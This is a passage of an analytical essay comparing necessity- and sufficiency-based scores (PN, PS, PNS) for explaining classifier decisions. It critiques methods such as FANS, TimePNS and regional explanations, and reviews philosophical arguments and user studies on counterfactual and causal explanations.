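Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that returns 1 if x₁ − x₂ is more than 1 and 0 otherwise, ignoring x₃. The input has all three features equal to 1, and the baseline values are all 0. Replacing any combination of features with their baseline values leaves the output unchanged, so ordinary methods give both x₁ and x₃ a score of zero. FANS can tell them apart because it also considers inputs with a similar x₁ but a different x₂. If x₂ is −0.5, for example, replacing x₁ with 0 changes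 the output from 1 to 0.

However, this evidence comes from other inputs. Replacing x₁ makes no difference for the input we wanted to explain, so FANS is closer here to describing how the model uses x₁ in general than to explaining one prediction.

#### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared FANS with 18 other methods, using those that suited each kind of data. Three of their benchmarks contain images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The other three are graphs, or networks of linked items. Two link scientific papers by citation (Citeseer and Pubmed), and the third is an artificial network (BACommunity).

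FANS had the best score, or tied for it, in 20 of 22 comparisons. On Citeseer, removing the features it selected changed 76% of predictions, compared with 52% for the next best method, and keeping only those features never changed a prediction. Some of its other leads were tiny, such as 63.6 against 63.5 in one test on CIFAR10.

Only one of the 22 comparisons checked explanations against a known correct answer. Chen and colleagues knew which links in the artificial network the explanation should contain, and measured how many appeared in each method's top 12. FANS came third with 0.58, behind methods that scored 0.62 and 0.60. On most of the other measures, explanations score higher if they change or preserve predictions, which is close to what FANS maximizes.

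They also ran FANS on the two citation networks with each half removed in turn. Without the sufficiency half, keeping the selected features preserved the prediction much less often. Without the necessity half, removing the selected features changed the prediction much less often, and the selected sets were less sparse.

In theory, FANS maximizes PNS by adjusting how similar the sampled inputs must be and how large a difference counts as a changed prediction. In practice, it sets both by rules of thumb. Chen and colleagues call this the method's main limitation.

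### TimePNS

Explanations of time series, such as heart recordings, have to pick out the moments and signals that matter. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that detects heart attacks from the traces of several electrodes. During a heart attack, the ST segment of the trace often rises at some electrodes and falls at the opposite ones. In the paper's example, keeping either the raised or the lowered segment preserves the diagnosis. But the classifier relies mainly on the raised segment, so masking it reverses the diagnosis, while masking the lowered one has no effect.

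In the example, the diagnosis supposedly survives when only the lowered segment is kept and everything else, including the raised segment, is replaced. Yet replacing the raised segment alone reverses the diagnosis. Both can be true only if the rest of the patient's real trace counts against a heart attack, or if the replacement values happen to count in favour of one. Otherwise the lowered segment can't be sufficient, because it doesn't overlap with a set whose replacement reverses the decision.

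Ma and colleagues define PNS as the probability that a prediction both stays the same when we keep the selected parts and changes when we replace them. FANS uses nearly the same joint probability but swaps the names of its two halves. The probability that removing the selected parts changes the prediction, given that keeping them preserves it, is called PN in TimePNS and PS in FANS. The names differ because FANS treats a changed prediction as the effect, while TimePNS treats a preserved one as the effect. PN scores from the two methods therefore measure different quantities, as do PS scores.

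Ma and colleagues consider PNS too expensive to maximize directly, so their method, TimePNS, works in two stages:

1. Train a network to select a small number of moments and signals that preserve the prediction when random values replace the rest. At the same time, train another network to describe the series by a few hidden factors and to learn how these affect one another over time.
2. Change one hidden factor at one moment, work out the consequences for the other factors, and turn the result back into a time series. Run the classifier on it and record how far its confidence in the original prediction falls. Then use these falls to train a filter that plays down the factors with little effect, and adjust the selection accordingly.

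Changing hidden factors instead of raw measurements should produce more realistic series, because a change at one moment carries through to later ones. But the test changes only one factor at a time. If either of two factors is enough on its own for the prediction, changing one has no effect, so the test doesn't favor keeping either. Only a separate part of the training, which rewards the filter for preserving the prediction, discourages dropping both.

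On three artificial datasets with known answers, TimePNS ranked the relevant parts better than six other methods. It scored 0.75, 0.92 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best of the other methods scored 0.69, 0.90 and 0.83. TimeX, an earlier method, was better at finding all the relevant parts on two of the three datasets, scoring 0.90 to TimePNS's 0.80 on one of them. This may be because filtering out parts that seem unnecessary also removes some relevant ones.

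Ma and colleagues compared TimePNS, TimeX and its successor TimeX++ on one recording from the Epilepsy dataset. Each method selected half of the recording, and each half preserved the classifier's prediction. Removing the selected half lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.740 for TimePNS, 0.514 for TimeX++ and only 0.001 for TimeX. The three explanations were equally sufficient but differed greatly in necessity, though one recording can't show how common such differences are. In a broader test on three real datasets, Ma and colleagues looked only at the parts on which TimePNS and an earlier method disagreed. In five of six comparisons, replacing the parts that only TimePNS had selected changed the classifier's output more than replacing those that only the earlier method had selected.

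NSEG, which Ruichu Cai and others introduced in 2022, explains graph classifiers by finding the part of the graph with the highest lower bound on PNS. When Chen and colleagues tested it on the two citation networks, keeping the parts it selected always preserved the prediction, but removing them changed only 16% of predictions on one network and 7.5% on the other. So a method designed around PNS can still return explanations that are sufficient but rarely necessary. Ma and colleagues cite work from 2025 that uses PNS to judge whether the individual reasoning steps a language model writes are necessary and sufficient for its final answer.

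### Regions of inputs

The regional explanations of Chen and colleagues (2026), which have the same first author as FANS, describe a model's behaviour across many cases instead of one. Their method looks for an input region and an output region, such as "a probability of at least 0.8", so that the model's output falls in the output region almost exactly when its input falls in the input region. A curved boundary defined by a quadratic equation encloses the input region, and a mask limits the number of features involved.

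Unlike Pearl's PNS, this approach gives a region a lower score if it requires the ice cream to be sold out, because some fires that happened while the shop still had ice cream then fall outside the region.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with 17 others on four datasets, and it had the highest score on each: 0.99 for mushrooms, 0.75 for German credit, 0.98 for another credit dataset, and 0.95 for phishing websites. On the German credit data, LENS scored 0.51 and LEWIS 0.46. LENS and LEWIS don't produce regions, so Chen and colleagues converted the features those methods selected into boxes, which may partly explain the low scores.

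#### Comparing one applicant with another

The score is the rate at which the output occurs inside the region times the rate at which it does not occur outside. For a single feature, this is P(y | x) · P(y' | x'). Chen and colleagues estimate the two rates from separate samples of cases. The next table shows the score for the loan rule and for giving a phone number, which the bank ignores.

| Feature | P(y \| x) | P(y' \| x') | Product | Pearl's PNS |
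|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| No recent default | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| High income | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Phone number | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0 |

The product is the probability that one randomly chosen applicant with the feature gets the loan and *another* applicant without it doesn't, whereas PNS is the probability that the *same* applicant would get the loan with the feature and not without it. The two applicants compared in the product may also differ in other features, and the bank may have treated them differently for that reason, so even a phone number scores 0.25.

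Under exogeneity and monotonicity, PNS is P(y | x) − P(y | x'), and a little algebra gives the error:

product − PNS = P(y | x') · P(y' | x).

The error is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for a clean record and 0.2 × 0.08, or about 0.02, for a high income. It is zero for the guarantor because the bank never refuses anyone who has one. The error is therefore small for very good explanations and largest for poor ones, and it makes poor explanations look better than they are.

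Without monotonicity the product can also be too low, as it is for the lender who approves online applicants on heads and branch applicants on tails. An applicant would get a loan online but not at a branch only if the coin lands heads, so the PNS of applying online is 0.5, but the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The product would be correct if the lender made each decision with a fresh coin toss, but Chen and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic models.

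The error doesn't change which method comes first. The paper's PNS figures are almost exactly the products of the two rates it also reports. If we instead subtract the rate of the output outside the region from the rate inside it, the new method still has the highest score on all four datasets, but LENS's score on the German credit data drops from 0.51 to about 0.43.

To train their regions, Chen and colleagues use a different formula, which they present as an approximation of the same score. It takes the other features from one case at a time, multiplies the two rates for that case, and then averages over all cases. Multiplying first compares people with themselves, whereas averaging first compares them with others. With a single yes-or-no feature, each rate for a given case is either 0 or 1, so the average is exactly Pearl's PNS, which is 0.40 for a clean record and 0.72 for a high income.

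### Two features with the same PNS

Even a correct PNS can hide an important difference. Suppose the bank keeps its rule, but 10% of applicants have a guarantor, 90% have a clean record and five in nine have a high income. The bank then approves 495 of 900 applicants.

| Feature | Approved applicants who needed it | Refused applicants it would help | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 45 of the 90 who have one | 405 of the 405 who lack one | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
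| No recent default | 405 of the 486 who have a clean record | 45 of the 81 who don't | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Each feature makes the difference for 450 of the 900 applicants, so a lender who wants to know how many decisions depend on each can rely on PNS. A refused applicant with a recent default and no guarantor can't use it to choose between clearing her record and finding a guarantor, because PNS is the same for both. A guarantor would certainly get her the loan, while a clean record would do so only if she also had a high income. PNS also doesn't help an approved customer who has both features and wonders which one mattered more for people like her. Most approved applicants with a clean record needed it, but only half of those with a guarantor did.

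PNS can also mislead a regulator who compares lenders. In the original population, a high income has a PNS of 0.36 both at the bank that added a random final check and at the bank that joined the public loan scheme. But among refused applicants with low incomes, a high income would secure the loan for 40% at the bank with the check and 90% at the bank with the scheme.

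## Why explanation work has favoured one of the two

A joint score can hide whether a feature is mainly necessary or mainly sufficient, so people who explain a decision often still have to choose between the two. Most explanation methods build in this choice, but researchers disagree about which one the methods measure.

Watson and colleagues think sufficiency is the main quantity of interest in most applications, whether for the classifier's decision or for the alternative. Ma and colleagues think methods for explaining time series mostly look for parts that preserve a prediction, though they describe only a few prominent methods and give no count. Mothilal and colleagues think LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency, but that counterfactual explanations identify necessary features. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports over 100 methods for generating counterfactual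 explanations, so they are a large part of the field. But Leila Amgoud and Martin Cooper classify such methods in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* and conclude that nearly all of them give sufficient reasons.

| Family of methods | What the method does | What researchers say it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, such as Anchors | Keeps a few features and varies the rest | Sufficiency |
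| Masks for time series, such as TimeX | Keeps some moments and signals and replaces the rest | Sufficiency |
| Feature scores, such as SHAP and LIME | Varies many sets of features and works out an average effect for each feature | Sufficiency, according to Mothilal and colleagues |
| Counterfactual explanations | Changes the input as little as possible to get a different decision | Necessity, according to Mothilal and colleagues; sufficiency, according to Watson and colleagues and Amgoud and Cooper |
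| Scores based on Pearl's definitions, such as LEWIS | Adds or removes a feature across a group of cases | Both, separately |
| Joint scores, such as FANS and TimePNS | Combines keeping a set of features with removing it | Both, together |

### Two names for the same counterfactual

The conflict over counterfactual explanations is partly about wording. Suppose the bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her that she would have got it with a high income. Mothilal and colleagues would say that her low income was necessary for the refusal, while Watson and colleagues would say that a high income is sufficient for approval. Both claims describe the same counterfactual, so they have the same probability.

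It is hard to dispute that sufficiency is the main quantity of interest. Sufficiency for the *alternative* decision, which Watson and colleagues include, covers most of what other researchers call necessity.

Amgoud and Cooper distinguish necessary reasons from sufficient reasons. They call part of an input a necessary reason if every possible replacement for it would change the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of new values that would change the decision. The two are equivalent for a feature with two values, but not for features with more. In one of their examples, Alice earns $20,000 and isn't eligible for a loan, but she would be if she earned $35,000. An income of $35,000 is therefore a sufficient reason. Her income of $20,000 isn't a necessary reason, because she presumably wouldn't be eligible on $19,000 either.

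It is also doubtful that SHAP and LIME measure sufficiency in particular. Shapley values are the same whether we average a feature's contributions to keep scores or to removal scores. For the approved applicant with a guarantor, a clean record and a high income, adding the guarantor to a set of features raises the set's *removal* score by 0, 0.08, 0.40 or 0.44, depending on what the set already contains. The weighted average is 0.23, the same as for keep scores. Mothilal and colleagues describe LIME as estimating the rate of the decision with a feature minus the rate without it. Under exogeneity and monotonicity, that difference is PNS, which counts necessity and sufficiency alike.

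Keeping parts of an input still differs from changing them. For the same applicant, keeping her guarantor is enough to ensure approval, but reversing the approval requires changing two features. No choice of labels can turn one of these answers into the other. Rules and masks therefore favour sufficiency, while counterfactual explanations show how the decision could have been different, and neither approach dominates the field.

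Counterfactual explanations may be popular for reasons that have little to do with any view about necessity. Warren and colleagues list three reasons for their popularity: they comply with data protection law, they can support recourse, and people explain things to each other this way.

### Reasons to prefer necessity

PN is about what actually happened, so it suits questions of blame. Courts already ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's action. An applicant who suspects a bank of discrimination similarly wants to know whether it would have approved her if she had belonged to another group.

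However, necessity can miss discrimination completely. Beckers describes a firm that hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects them. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. A religious candidate would still have been rejected if she had not been religious, so the probability of necessity for her religion is zero, even though Billy rejected her because of it. Beckers therefore proposes judging fairness by whether a protected characteristic was an actual cause of the decision along an unfair path, such as the one through Billy. That requires knowing how the firm reached its decision. Anyone who saw only the inputs and outputs would see that the firm rejects everybody but could not distinguish it from a firm that isn't hiring.

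Billy and Cindy are an extreme case of a common problem. When several features would each have been enough, no single one is necessary. Under the loan rule, 56 of every 100 applicants are approved, and 9 of those have a guarantor as well as a clean record and a high income. These nine could have lost any one of the three and still got the loan, so an explanation that lists only individually necessary features would be blank for them.

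#### Are necessary reasons shorter?

Another argument for necessity is that it produces shorter explanations, as the loan rule illustrates. For 91 of every 100 applicants, changing one feature is enough to reverse the decision. Only the 20 with a guarantor have a single feature that guarantees the decision they got. The other 80 need two features. A refusal, for example, requires both the lack of a guarantor and either a default or a low income.

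But this depends on the rule. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least one of ten conditions, and half of applicants meet each one. Any single condition an approved applicant meets guarantees her loan. To reverse the approval, we would have to change every condition she meets, which is five on average.

Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons are more compact than sufficient ones, because they don't have to list every new value that would change the decision. They illustrate this with a classifier that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and her favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing). It chooses the beach if the weather is hot, the mountains if it is mild and she likes climbing or if it is freezing and she likes skiing, and otherwise the cinema. "Hot" is the only necessary reason that applies to every decision for the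 beach, whereas they count eight sufficient reasons against the beach.

That count exaggerates the difference. Two of the eight entries are "mild" and "freezing", and the other six are redundant because they are complete descriptions of days that were mild or freezing. Without those six, the comparison is one against two.

A decision may also have no necessary reason. No temperature or activity is common to all the decisions for the mountains, or to all those for the cinema, so six of the nine possible inputs have no necessary reason of this general kind. Some of these six do have one if we look at each decision separately. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, changing either the temperature or the activity would always rule out the mountains. But on a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, there is nothing whose replacement always changes the decision. The same will often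 be true of numerical features such as Alice's income, because changing the number slightly usually doesn't change the decision.

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem more compatible with human preferences. They infer this from research showing that people like short explanations. They didn't ask anyone to compare necessary and sufficient reasons, so the conclusion is a conjecture.

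#### Lipton's preference

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that we prefer necessary causes to merely sufficient ones. Suppose beetles of some species grow long wings only in warm conditions, and only if they have at least one of two mutations. Warmth is necessary for long wings, but neither mutation is, since a beetle could have the other one instead. On Lipton's view, warmth therefore explains a beetle's long wings better than its mutation does, even if we know which mutation it has.

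This doesn't support PN in particular. A beetle with only one of the mutations would have had ordinary wings without it, so for that beetle the mutation was as necessary as the warmth. The warmth stands out only when we compare all long-winged beetles for what they have in common, which is closer to recall than to Pearl's necessity.

### Reasons to prefer sufficiency

Someone who wants to predict new decisions has good reason to prefer sufficiency. The rule "the bank approves anyone with a guarantor" applies to the next applicant, but we can't infer anything definite about anyone else from "this applicant needed her high income". This is also why sufficiency fits methods that explain decisions with rules. However, the relevant measure of sufficiency for prediction is precision, not PS. If we know only that the next applicant has a high income, the probability that the bank will approve her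 is 0.92. The PS of 0.90 leaves out people who would be approved whatever they earned.

Recourse is a weaker argument for favouring sufficiency than it appears. For a refused applicant with a low income, the probability that a high income would be sufficient for approval equals the probability that her low income was necessary for the refusal, so the number is equally useful to her under either name.

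For recourse, it matters more whether the advice accounts for everything else that would change. In the example from Beckers, the bank lends to anyone whose income plus five times their savings is over 225,000, and 30% of income goes into savings. Suppose it refuses a woman with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. If her savings stayed the same, she would need an income of just over 100,000. If they grew with her income, just over 85,000 would be enough. The second target is easier to reach, but the bank would still refuse her at that income if she spent the extra savings.

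#### Woodward and Beckers on action

Some researchers defend sufficiency because they think explanations should guide action. The philosopher James Woodward held that a good explanation can answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" by showing how changing the factors it cites would change the outcome. But this requirement fits counterfactual explanations at least as well as explanations based on sufficiency, because a factor can be sufficient for an outcome without making any difference to it.

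Beckers, who builds on Woodward, recommends sufficient explanations for people who want to know when an action guarantees an outcome. He recommends counterfactual explanations for people who have already received an outcome and want to change it, because he thinks sufficiency alone is "of little value" to them.

In one of his examples, a short circuit starts a fire in an office building, the sprinklers come on, and the building survives. As long as the sprinklers work, a fire is sufficient for the building not to burn down, because it sets them off. But this doesn't mean that starting fires protects buildings. The absence of a fire is also sufficient, whether or not the sprinklers work.

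Woodward gave two further reasons that do favour sufficiency. He argued that people prefer a cause that can produce the effect without help. If a third mutation gave beetles long wings at any temperature, it would be a better explanation than warmth combined with one of the other two. He also considered a cause better if it would still have produced the effect under somewhat different conditions. The keep test measures almost exactly this kind of robustness. Both reasons are claims about what makes an explanation good, not evidence that sufficient explanations help people understand a classifier better.

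#### Features that the classifier doesn't use

Ma and colleagues object that sufficiency credits features that merely accompany the ones a classifier relies on. They add that this pairing may not hold in new data, which would make the explanation unreliable.

Whether this happens depends on the definition of sufficiency. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a high income, and the bank approves exactly those applicants. Of them, 90% have a gold credit card, compared with 10% of the other applicants, but the bank ignores the card.

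| Measure for the gold card | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 |
| Keep score, drawing incomes from people who hold the card | 0.90 |
| Keep score, drawing incomes from all applicants | 0.50 |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 0.50 |
| PS, if getting a card doesn't affect income | 0 |

The objection therefore applies to precision and to keep tests that preserve the association between card and income. It doesn't apply to PS, or to a keep test that breaks the association, as long as we compare its result with the overall approval rate.

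Preserving the association between cards and income also distorts the removal test. The card scores zero whether or not we preserve it, which seems to favour necessity, but the score for income becomes too low. If we remove a card-holder's high income and draw a new one from other people with cards, we get another high income nine times out of ten, so income has a removal score of 0.10 even though it is the only feature the bank uses.

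Researchers who study time series might also favour sufficiency because removing part of a recording makes it unrealistic, a difficulty Ma and colleagues mention when they turn to necessity. The keep test has the same problem, often to a greater degree. If an explanation covers a tenth of a recording, the removal test replaces that tenth, while the keep test replaces the other nine tenths.

### Which explanations people use better

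Researchers have tested few of these claims on people. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

In one experiment, 127 participants learned to predict the output of an imaginary app called SafeLimit. The app judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their weight, their sex, how much they drank, how long they took and whether they had eaten. Participants first made predictions for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each. One group also received counterfactual explanations, for example that 3 units of alcohol instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. Another group received causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third saw only the outcome. All three groups then made predictions for 40 new people without help.

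| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Participants who saw counterfactual explanations made significantly more correct predictions than those who saw only the outcome, but not significantly more than those who saw causal explanations. Warren and colleagues report the first difference as 0.22 standard deviations, although their averages and spreads imply nearly 0.6. The counterfactual group rated their explanations as more satisfying than the causal group did, by 0.76 standard deviations, and trusted the app more, by 0.88 standard deviations. Neither rating was significantly higher than in the outcome-only group, so participants may have disliked the causal explanations more than they liked the counterfactual ones.

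In this experiment, the causal and counterfactual explanations cited the same feature, and the researchers had picked each case so that changing this feature would reverse the app's decision. Every explanation therefore cited a necessary feature, but only the counterfactual explanation also gave a value that would have changed the outcome. The experiment thus did not compare necessary causes with sufficient ones, although Warren and colleagues note that people tend to undo necessary causes when they imagine how things might have gone differently, whereas the causes they cite in a causal explanation may be merely sufficient.

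#### Predicting an app and deciding for oneself

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, repeated the comparison with more evenly matched wording. In the counterfactual explanations, participants were told that someone would have been over the limit if she had drunk "more", without a number. Half the participants used the alcohol app, and half used an app with the same logic that judged whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe.

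In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful. The type of explanation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, after allowing for familiarity, but it made no detectable difference to how well people predicted the app's decisions. Familiarity mattered more. People predicted 66% of decisions correctly for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

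In the second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. This time the counterfactual explanations led to slightly better decisions, with explanation type accounting for about 3% of the variation. The difference in helpfulness was smaller than before and no longer significant.

The advantage also depended on the outcome. Counterfactual explanations led to better decisions when the outcome was good, and causal explanations when it was bad. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn more from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. The counterfactual "she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more" mentions it when the real outcome was good, and the causal "he was over the limit because he drank a lot" mentions it when the real outcome was bad. If they are right, the explanations helped because they mentioned the bad outcome,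 not because they conveyed necessity or sufficiency. The result also casts doubt on the view that people who receive bad news learn most from counterfactual explanations, since causal explanations worked better when the outcome was bad.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews several, including an early one in which explanations of why something did *not* happen worked no better than other kinds. In another, people followed an app's advice even when it was wrong. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites one study in which counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust but not accuracy, and another in which they improved comprehension but not confidence. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a comparison in smart homes with only 17 participants,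 recruited through personal contacts. In one of the six scenes, nobody could have changed any of the relevant conditions, and the counterfactual and causal explanations differed only in wording.

#### Which causes people pick

Experiments in which people choose the cause themselves are more relevant to necessity and sufficiency. Celar and Byrne cite work by Mandel and Lehman on a car crash. People who explained what caused the crash tended to mention the drunk driver, while people who imagined how it could have been avoided tended to mention background conditions, such as the victim's route home. The crash depended on both kinds of cause, and the kind people mentioned varied with the task.

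How unusual a cause is also matters. Pearl's example of the match and the oxygen couldn't show whether people respond to PS or to rarity. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, separated the two explanations. In their experiment, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar only if he gets a green ball from the left box and a blue one from the right. He gets both. The researchers varied the chance of each colour independently from 10% to 100%. They asked 999 people how far they agreed that the green ball caused Joe to win, and collected 4,964 ratings.

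The PS of the green ball is the chance of drawing a blue one, so PS predicts that ratings for green will fall as blue becomes rarer, which they did. But ratings also rose as green became rarer, which PS can't explain, because it doesn't depend on how common the cause itself is. People seem to respond to both sufficiency and the cause's rarity.

In a second experiment, either ball was enough to win. PS is then 1 for both colours, and the PN of green is the chance of *not* drawing blue. People rated green higher when it was more common, which neither probability predicts. Morris and colleagues also found that the effect of the other ball reversed, as PN predicts, since green is more likely to have been necessary when blue is rare.

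They discuss a theory by Icard and colleagues that uses both ideas. According to this theory, people sometimes imagine that the cause was absent, and then consider whether it was necessary. At other times they imagine that it was present, and consider whether it would generally be sufficient. They imagine common events more often than rare ones. In the simplified version that Morris and colleagues tested, the rating should be

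P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency.

When Joe needs both balls and has a 10% chance of drawing green and a 90% chance of drawing blue, green should score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and blue should score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. When either ball is enough and he draws both, neither was necessary and each was sufficient, so the score equals the probability of the cause. This explains why people rate common causes higher in that case, but not why the other ball's rarity matters. Morris and colleagues also found other patterns that none of the theories they considered describes well.

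*Plural Causes* likewise names the causal rule and the normality of events as the two main influences on which cause people select, and adds that people are willing to select more than one. If this is correct, people may have no general preference for necessity or sufficiency. They would care more about necessity for rare features, such as a guarantor, and more about sufficiency for common ones, such as a clean record. Applying this to classifiers is conjecture, since the experiments used casino games and everyday stories.

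### Matching the score to the question

The best reason to prefer one score is that it measures what someone wants to know. Under the loan rule, several reasonable questions about a high income have different answers.

| Who is asking | Question | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refused applicant with a low income | Would a high income have got me the loan? | PS | 0.90 |
| An approved applicant with a high income | Would the bank have refused me without it? | PN | 0.78 |
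| A broker with a new client who has a high income | Will the bank approve her? | Precision | 0.92 |
| A regulator | How many of the bank's decisions depend on income? | PNS | 0.72 |

These answers are fairly close, but the choice can matter much more for other models. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) examines language models that cite three features as reasons for their own answers. It compares how the three rank by necessity with how they rank by sufficiency. When the models monitored prompts, the average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.38 and 0.87, depending on the model. When they recommended advisors, it was only 0.18 to 0.35. (With only three features, one swap of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the figures for single answers are very coarse.)

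The order in which the models listed their reasons didn't consistently follow either score. Sonnet 5's order correlated at 0.57 with necessity and 0.27 with sufficiency when it recommended advisors, and at 0.57 and 0.70 when it monitored prompts. So its first reason is a much better guide to what was most sufficient when it monitors prompts than when it recommends advisors.

Choosing between necessity and sufficiency doesn't settle which tool to use. LIME and SHAP are both supposed to measure sufficiency, but in the hospital data that Mothilal and colleagues studied, LIME ranked patients' main complaints as most important, while SHAP ranked demographic features highest. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, gave the most weight to features that the hospital records when it first assesses a patient.

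Some people want to know what they can change without losing a decision they like. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) points out that AI researchers have paid little attention to explanations that answer this question, although psychologists have studied them much more. One of its examples is a job applicant who would have been hired even if he had asked for remote, part-time work. Such an explanation shows that some features were not necessary, so the others, together with the new values, are sufficient.

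Beckers describes a customer who needs this kind of answer. She has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000, of which 50,000 came from an initial deposit. The bank would approve her at any income, because five times her deposit is already over 225,000. Her income therefore wasn't necessary, but knowing that doesn't help her if she is thinking of changing jobs and spending her savings. Her present income is sufficient by itself, so if she keeps her job she can spend all her savings. If she takes a job that pays 200,000, she has to keep just over 5,000 in savings.
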